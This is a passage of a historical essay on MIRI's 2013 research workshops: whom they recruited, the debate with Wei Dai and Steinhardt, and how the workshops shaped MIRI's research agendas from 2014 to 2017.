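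Steinhardt did not expect decision theory to be relevant to AI safety and was not convinced that anyone needed to prove systems safe. Four months after hosting a workshop on decision theory, Muehlhauser said program synthesis might be even more likely to be useful, though he wasn't sure. He also doubted that Steinhardt's way of presenting the problem would lead researchers to the questions Yudkowsky cared about. By then MIRI's director and its only full-time researcher disagreed about both methods and the institute's purpose.

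### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, took Friendly AI more seriously than Steinhardt did, but in a 2013 discussion with Muehlhauser on LessWrong he argued that promoting it might do harm. In his view, every reasonable approach so far seemed to require at least twice the resources of an ordinary AI project, so careful builders would probably lose to careless ones. The research also overlapped with research on how to build powerful AI at all. MIRI's workshops would attract people who might become interested in the technical problems for their own sake. Those people would publish papers and draw in others, and MIRI would be unable to stop them if it later decided that this was a mistake.

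Dai wanted MIRI to put this effort into strategy, with workshops and open debate about how to reach a good outcome. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI already did much of this, since it paid Shulman's salary and most of its publications were about strategy. He had always considered Friendly AI extremely hard, but he thought an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it would be better than one with 40.

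Dai disputed even this, arguing that an AI with almost the right goals might be worse than one indifferent to people, because a small error in goals that concern human experience could produce suffering on a huge scale. Muehlhauser accepted that this could happen, but thought technical work was the best way to find out how likely it was. That reply was unlikely to satisfy someone who believed the work itself was dangerous.

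On strategy, Muehlhauser argued that new insights took a lot of work. Bostrom's book, he said, had taken years and might contain nothing new to insiders. Dai answered that the insiders' unpublished ideas were of little use to anyone else, and that he found it easy to write down his own. Muehlhauser agreed that more should be public and said he had tried many ways to get it written. He promised a quick, unpolished post on one strategic question, but according to a later comment in the discussion, this experiment failed. Dai's most serious question was how MIRI would get everyone to stop if its work began to speed up AI. Muehlhauser suggested that they talk in person with Yudkowsky, and the question was not answered in the discussion.

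Claude, the Anthropic model that did most of the mathematics in the 2026 work on trust between logical inductors, is a neural network that learned from data and answers questions in English. That supports Steinhardt's confidence in statistical methods, and his and Amodei's view that a question-answering system was plausible, though Claude may not be the goal-free kind that Yudkowsky thought so difficult. Claude's mathematical work also gives some support to Karnofsky's expectation that better AI would help with these problems, although the results are provisional. But a system's usefulness does not settle whether good behaviour in tests will continue once it is far more capable than its testers, whether a system that rewrites itself many times needs proofs, or, as Dai asked, whether MIRI's efforts to attract people to the subject did more good than harm.

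## Whom the workshops recruited and how they set the research of 2014 to 2017

Dai had assumed, in objecting, that the workshops would draw people into the subject, and they did. Thirty-five researchers, including Yudkowsky, took part in 2013, and seven more came only for a first day of tutorials. MIRI hired nearly all its new researchers from this group until the end of 2015, and three of the group's subjects became headings in MIRI's research agenda.

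### Who came in 2013

According to MIRI's review of the year, 15 of the 35 had a doctorate: nine in mathematics, four in computer science, one in cognitive science, and one in philosophy and computer science together. Three held a university post of assistant professor or higher, and three were women. Most of the others were graduate students, postdocs or independent researchers.

The participant lists on MIRI's calendar show that 14 people came to more than one workshop that year and 21 came to only one, although the six who first came in December had no chance to return. First-time participants gave a median rating of 8.5, on a scale from 0 to 10, for how happy they were to have come. Guests tend to rate their hosts generously, so the number who came back is probably better evidence that the week was worth their time.

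MIRI began taking applications for future workshops in June 2013. By the end of the year it had received 227, not counting spam and applications from people who plainly could not do mathematical research. It had assessed 180 of them and judged 60 promising, and 23 of those applicants attended a workshop in 2013. MIRI had had little or no previous contact with about half of the 23.

Some visitors already worked on closely related questions. Campbell-Moore came to the Oxford workshop in November, and her supervisor Leitgeb visited on the first day. Some of the academic attention to Christiano's probabilistic logic therefore probably came through personal contact.

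### The reading list and Nate Soares

MIRI also tried to prepare people it had not met. *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* explains that people kept asking what to study, and that "math and theoretical computer science" was too vague an answer. A member of MIRI's staff and several interns chose specific subjects, matched them with courses at four leading universities, and added online courses for everybody else. MIRI put the list on its website in March 2013. About a dozen people wrote to MIRI about it that year. The list had more visitors than the donations page, which every page of the site linked to.

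Its best-known reader was Nate Soares, who worked at Google. In *The mechanics of my recent productivity*, he estimates that he studied for slightly under 500 hours, without serious harm to his job or social life. He also had time in November for a challenge to write a novel in a month. Besides the textbooks, he read several of MIRI's papers and summarized two, on probabilistic logic and on tiling agents. At the December workshop he tested his understanding against that of the other participants.

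MIRI believed that Soares could not have attended without first studying several of the textbooks. It hired him three months later. In June 2015, less than eighteen months after his first workshop, Soares wrote in *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a post on an online forum, that he had just taken over from Muehlhauser as executive director. He is one case, and nobody knows how many readers started the list and gave up, but a web page is a small expense for helping to produce even one researcher.

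### Whom MIRI hired

Jed McCaleb, a new donor, gave MIRI about $525,000 in 2013. In MIRI's *2014 review* (2015), Muehlhauser wrote that the gift let the research programme grow faster than he had planned.

Muehlhauser announced the first two hires, Fallenstein and Soares, in a short talk at a party of more than a hundred guests. In the text of the talk, given in *One medical expansion of MIRI*, he invited long-time followers to note the date: "March 2014, MIRI starts building its Friendly AI team." In its own announcement, MIRI credited Fallenstein with contributions to cooperation by proof and parametric polymorphism, and said that Soares had shown in December that he could help in several ways, including by writing. MIRI also took on two people part-time, Robby Bensinger to work with Yudkowsky on describing open problems and Katja Grace to study forecasting.

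The table lists the researchers MIRI hired up to early 2017 and the workshops they had attended by the end of 2015.

| Researcher | Joined MIRI | Workshops attended by the end of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | April 2014 | Four in 2013, then May 2014 and all six in 2015 |
| Nate Soares | April 2014 | December 2013, then May 2014 and all six in 2015 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | March 2015 | April and September 2013, May 2014, then all six in 2015 |
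| Jessica Taylor | August 2015 | April 2013 |
| Andrew Critch | September 2015 | April and July 2013 |
| Scott Garrabrant | December 2015 | May 2015 |
| Abram Demski | Had signed on by October 2016 | July 2013, June 2015 |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Early 2017 | November 2012, April and July 2013, May 2014 |
| Sam Eisenstat | Early 2017 | May 2015 |

The 2013 workshops clearly worked as a way to find staff. The research team had six members at the end of 2015, because Soares had moved to running the institute. Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor and Critch had all attended the April 2013 workshop, and only Garrabrant had attended none of the workshops in 2013.

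Recruiting through the workshops was slow, though. Taylor and Critch joined more than two years after their first workshop. Muehlhauser admitted that the research programme had grown less in 2014 than he wanted, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruitment projects. MIRI also knew some of the people in the table before the workshops. Fallenstein was already a research associate when the April workshop began, and Herreshoff had been working with Yudkowsky for years. For people like them, a workshop was more like a long job interview, which was part of its original purpose.

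Bárász, another member of the four-person trial, also accepted an offer. In an online question session in October 2016, MIRI (2016) named him and Demski as its next two research fellows. The following March, MIRI (2017) announced the hiring of Herreshoff and Eisenstat, who both came from Google.

### Those who worked elsewhere

Christiano had supplied the main idea of the first workshop, but he did not join the staff. He stayed at Berkeley and kept working with MIRI's researchers. By November 2017 he was at OpenAI, and MIRI held a weekend workshop on how its agenda related to his research.

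His continued collaboration with Fallenstein and Taylor produced the theory of *reflective oracles*, which MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) counts among its most significant results of that year. An oracle here is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Such questions normally lead to paradoxes like the liar's, which a reflective oracle avoids by answering at random in borderline cases. Researchers can use it to describe agents that reason about other agents exactly as powerful as themselves.

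Jan Leike came to the 2013 Oxford workshop from the University of Freiburg and attended another workshop in June 2015, when he was at the Australian National University. With Taylor and Fallenstein, he then used reflective oracles to solve the *grain of truth problem* in game theory. Suppose two players learn each other's strategies by Bayes' rule. Each can learn only if its prior gives some probability to the strategy the other is actually using. But a player's best reply is often more complicated than any strategy the players considered, so each ends up using a strategy that the other had ruled out. With a reflective oracle, the set of strategies the players consider can include their best replies. The *Future of Humanity Institute Annual Review 2016* also lists their paper on the problem among the institute's work, since Leike was by then a research associate at Oxford.

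Ramana Kumar of Cambridge had also attended the 2013 Oxford workshop. He never joined the staff, but he later worked with Fallenstein on the proof assistant HOL. MIRI administered a grant of $36,750 for his part in the project.

Daniel Dewey, who attended in April and November 2013, stayed in Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute later held a workshop with MIRI to develop the technical agenda for AI safety, and Dewey, Christiano and Nick Bostrom took part.

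The April 2013 workshop was the only one on the calendar that Steinhardt attended. He continued to work on the safety of learning systems, and in 2016 he, Amodei, Christiano and others published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of safety problems in machine learning. MIRI soon began holding workshops on problems from that list.

### What Muehlhauser learned from 2013

Muehlhauser thought the 2013 workshops had met their three goals, which were to identify people to hire, expose more researchers to Friendly AI, and make progress on open problems. He was disappointed, though, by how little independent work had followed. He also estimated that MIRI had made about as much of its research public in 2013 as in the previous twelve years together, although those years had produced little technical work.

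He thought the participants had been too inexperienced. They were very bright, but nearly all were under thirty and few had published much. Older researchers would have known more about related results and tools, how to conduct research, and how to write for peer review. The July participants struggled without Gaifman's work, which gives this complaint some support.

Muehlhauser could find earlier academic work on something similar to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had written about agents that represent their own decisions. Schmidhuber had written about programs that rewrite themselves once they can prove that the change is an improvement. Engineers had studied "adjustable autonomy", or how much freedom to give a machine that nobody can fully trust yet. In Muehlhauser's view, none of this solved the institute's problems, but it showed that one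 could present those problems as ordinary questions in logic, economics or computer science without mentioning Friendly AI.

This is hard to reconcile with his observation that people who treated the problems purely as mathematics could produce nothing useful to MIRI. Soares took a similar view in the 2016 question session, where he described the ideal MIRI researcher as someone who has their own picture of what safe AI requires and chooses problems based on it rather than on what looks interesting. By that standard, a workshop for able mathematicians is only a first step in recruiting researchers.

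The remaining lesson was that unclear writing put good researchers off, and MIRI acted on it quickly. It held only one workshop in 2014, partly to give its researchers time to write up their results. It released 14 technical papers and reports that year, compared with ten in 2013, seven of which were the short notes from December. Several of the new papers were proper write-ups of 2013 results, including Sawin and Demski's theorem from July. MIRI also published a study guide to each area of its research. In 2015 LaVictoire wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for readers who wondered why so many of MIRI's papers cited it.

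### The technical agenda

The most important piece of writing was the research agenda, which Soares and Fallenstein wrote in late 2014 along with a set of supporting papers. MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) says they prepared these papers for a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where the new Future of Life Institute brought together leading AI researchers and people working on long-term risk. The agenda's readers were therefore quite different from LessWrong's. *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, a notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the agenda as written mainly for a technical audience that included AI scientists.

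The agenda has three parts. *High reliability* is about how to build an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has, and covers the first four topics in the table below. *Error tolerance* is about how people could correct an agent after making a mistake in its design, and *value specification* is about how to give it the right goal. The last column gives MIRI's own judgement of its progress in 2015.

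| Agenda topic | Place in the workshops of 2012 and 2013 | Progress in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | A topic in July, November and December 2013 | More than expected |
| Decision theory | The topic of September 2013 | Modest, as expected |
| Vingean reflection | A topic of every workshop except September 2013, as the Löbian obstacle or self-trust | Modest, as expected |
| Realistic world-models | Not a workshop topic; Yudkowsky and Bensinger described it on LessWrong from December 2013 | More than expected |
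| Error tolerance, including corrigibility | Not a workshop topic | Less than expected |
| Value specification, including value learning | Not a workshop topic | Limited, as expected |

Three of the six topics had been workshop subjects, and all three belong to the part on reliability. People around MIRI had already studied self-trust and decision theory for years. The 2013 workshops contributed precise problems and partial results, along with a number of people who understood them.

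Realistic world-models, which MIRI also called naturalized induction, is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent. The usual theories of learning place the learner outside the world and treat its observations as messages from that world. A real machine, including its sensors and memory, is a physical object that can be damaged or rebuilt.

*Corrigibility* is the property of an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off. The subject grew out of discussions outside the workshops. Yudkowsky had raised the off-switch puzzle with Steinhardt in October 2013, and the first paper on corrigibility, by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong, followed in 2014. All four had attended workshops in 2013, so the workshops did contribute people to the topic. According to a statement quoted in the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, the same paper introduced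 the term "AI alignment problem" for what MIRI had called the Friendly AI problem. MIRI gradually stopped using the old name in its research.

Value specification, the oldest part of the agenda, goes back to Yudkowsky's 2004 essay. MIRI had set it aside in 2013 as a philosophy problem. It had its own heading again in the agenda, but little of the work dealt with it, and MIRI called it a low priority for 2015. Steinhardt's complaint that MIRI was neglecting how an AI gets its goals was therefore still fair two years later.

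Some work from 2013 did not continue as a separate line of research. Cooperation by proof became part of decision theory, where Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem was the main published result of 2015. The set theory paper planned to follow Christiano's probabilistic logic does not appear among MIRI's publications for 2014 or 2015. Taylor, working with Fallenstein and Christiano, found that reflective oracles do not readily provide a probabilistic logic of that kind. MIRI also cut back its strategy work. It stopped prioritizing expert interviews in mid-2014, and from 2015 the forecasting research it supported appeared at AI Impacts, Grace's independent project.

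The researchers made their best progress on logical uncertainty. At the end of 2015 they split the problem into two requirements. A good reasoner should respect known logical relations. For instance, if a program cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those outputs should add up to at most 1. The reasoner should also notice patterns, such as 3 and 8 appearing about equally often among the digits of π. By early 2016 they had one algorithm for each requirement, but the two seemed incompatible. Logical induction satisfied both requirements later in 2016.

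In the 2016 question session, Soares recalled that a year earlier he had named five big open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. He now counted logical induction as serious progress on two of them, and perhaps three. He credited Garrabrant, who had not attended a workshop in 2013, though Taylor, Critch and Soares himself were among the paper's co-authors.

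In the same session, MIRI acknowledged that the research advisers of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, did not think the three topics from the workshops were likely to matter for safety. These topics were logical uncertainty, decision theory and Vingean reflection.

### From week-long meetings to weekends

The only workshop of 2014 ran from 3 to 11 May. Muehlhauser had planned to try several formats that year, and this one was for veterans only, so that nobody had to spend the first days on tutorials. Nine people came, including all four members of the November 2012 trial. No later workshop on MIRI's calendar lasted more than three days.

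In 2015 MIRI did the opposite and held six short introductory workshops for people new to its research:

- Three were on decision theory, in May, June and August.
- Two were on logical uncertainty, in May and August.
- One was on Vingean reflection, in June.

Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky attended all six workshops. Of the 40 other participants, only five had attended in 2013. The agenda's other three topics had no introductory workshop. MIRI was evidently teaching newcomers the subjects for which it already had well-defined problems, which were the subjects of 2013. Its stated aim was to ease a shortage of people able to do its kind of research. It also sponsored a three-week summer programme, set up with CFAR, for the same purpose.

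At the first of the six workshops, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about statements of the form "if the agent did this, that would happen". Roughly, he suggested that when several such statements are provable, the ones with short proofs should be trusted. Eisenstat, who also attended, refuted the conjecture with the agent whose payoff depends on whether PA is consistent, and then refuted a revised version. MIRI later hired both.

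MIRI's researchers and collaborators exchanged partial results on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a website they had used privately for several months before MIRI opened it to the public in March 2015. The forum continued the practice of reporting results quickly, which the participants of December 2013 had tried with seven short-turnaround reports. Researchers and collaborators wrote 139 posts there in 2015, and the calendar refers readers to particular posts for the projects begun at each introductory workshop. Results largely stopped waiting years for publication, although outsiders now had to follow a discussion spread across many posts.

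In 2014 MIRI also launched the MIRIx programme to support local groups of mathematicians and computer scientists who met without its staff to study its agenda. By March 2015 there were 14 active groups, and about 85 people had attended at least one of their workshops. MIRI planned to pay the most productive members for part-time research.

Eisenstat's *MIRIxUW workshop report* (2015) describes a one-day meeting of only four people, held in February at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They discussed three papers on logical uncertainty, by Fallenstein, Christiano and Demski, and spent most of the time on Christiano's. They worked through its definition of a distance between two sets of values until they understood why Christiano used it. One member noticed a connection with quantum logic. Eisenstat explained why some priors of the kind Fallenstein had proposed give probability 0 or 1 to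 sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. He concluded that the group most needed to learn more logic, and offered to lecture on it.

Eisenstat came to his first MIRI workshop three months later. The Los Angeles group produced a paper on patterns in mathematical truths, which Garrabrant wrote with five others. MIRI (2016) reported that one of the five, Evan Lloyd, had presented it at a conference on artificial general intelligence. In these two cases, the local groups did the early part of what the 2013 workshops had done, with much less effort from MIRI's staff.

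### Machine learning joins the series

In May and June 2016 MIRI held a series of talks and workshops on "robust and beneficial AI" with many academic visitors. The four workshops covered transparency, error tolerance, how to specify preferences, and agents that deal with other agents. Amodei had thought in 2013 that a great deal depended on transparency.

The first workshop on machine learning followed on 26–28 August 2016, with two more that year and a fourth in April 2017. They brought together people with a background in machine learning to work on long-term safety problems that could already be modelled in existing systems. Participants discussed, among other things, how to penalise an agent for side effects, how to judge whether an explanation of its plan is good, and how to design agents that pursue a goal only mildly, none of which had an obvious connection to Löb's theorem.

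The change followed a second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", which Taylor led. From August 2016 half of the research team worked on it and the other half stayed with the agenda of 2014. *MIRI update and fundraising case*, a discussion from that autumn, gives the reasoning. The new agenda is based on a pessimistic case, in which general AI may arrive soon and the systems are no better understood than the deep learning of 2016. MIRI was now preparing for the possibility that neural networks would prevail, although in 2013 Yudkowsky had thought they were losing to better-understood methods.

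According to MIRI's 2016 strategy update, the new programme was mainly about error tolerance and value specification, the two parts of the old agenda that no 2013 workshop had covered. Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and Armstrong, who had all attended the April 2013 workshop, were to work on it. So the people MIRI had recruited with problems in logic took up many of the questions its critics had preferred. MIRI also wrote in the update that Vingean reflection, which had dominated the 2013 workshops, was now receiving only occasional attention.

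The original series, "Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection", continued with its eighth and ninth meetings in August and November 2016, and most attendees were veterans. The eighth focused on decision theory, particularly the conditional statements on which Garrabrant's conjecture had failed.

MIRI's (2017) end-of-year plans sorted its research under new headings. One was *robust delegation*, the question of when an agent can safely hand a task to another, whether from a person to an AI or from an AI to its successor. It included value learning and most of the machine learning agenda. By then the calendar listed Critch at Berkeley and Taylor as independent. Both returned that November for the workshop on Christiano's research. Wei Dai also returned, four years after the decision theory workshop and his warning about where such meetings might lead.
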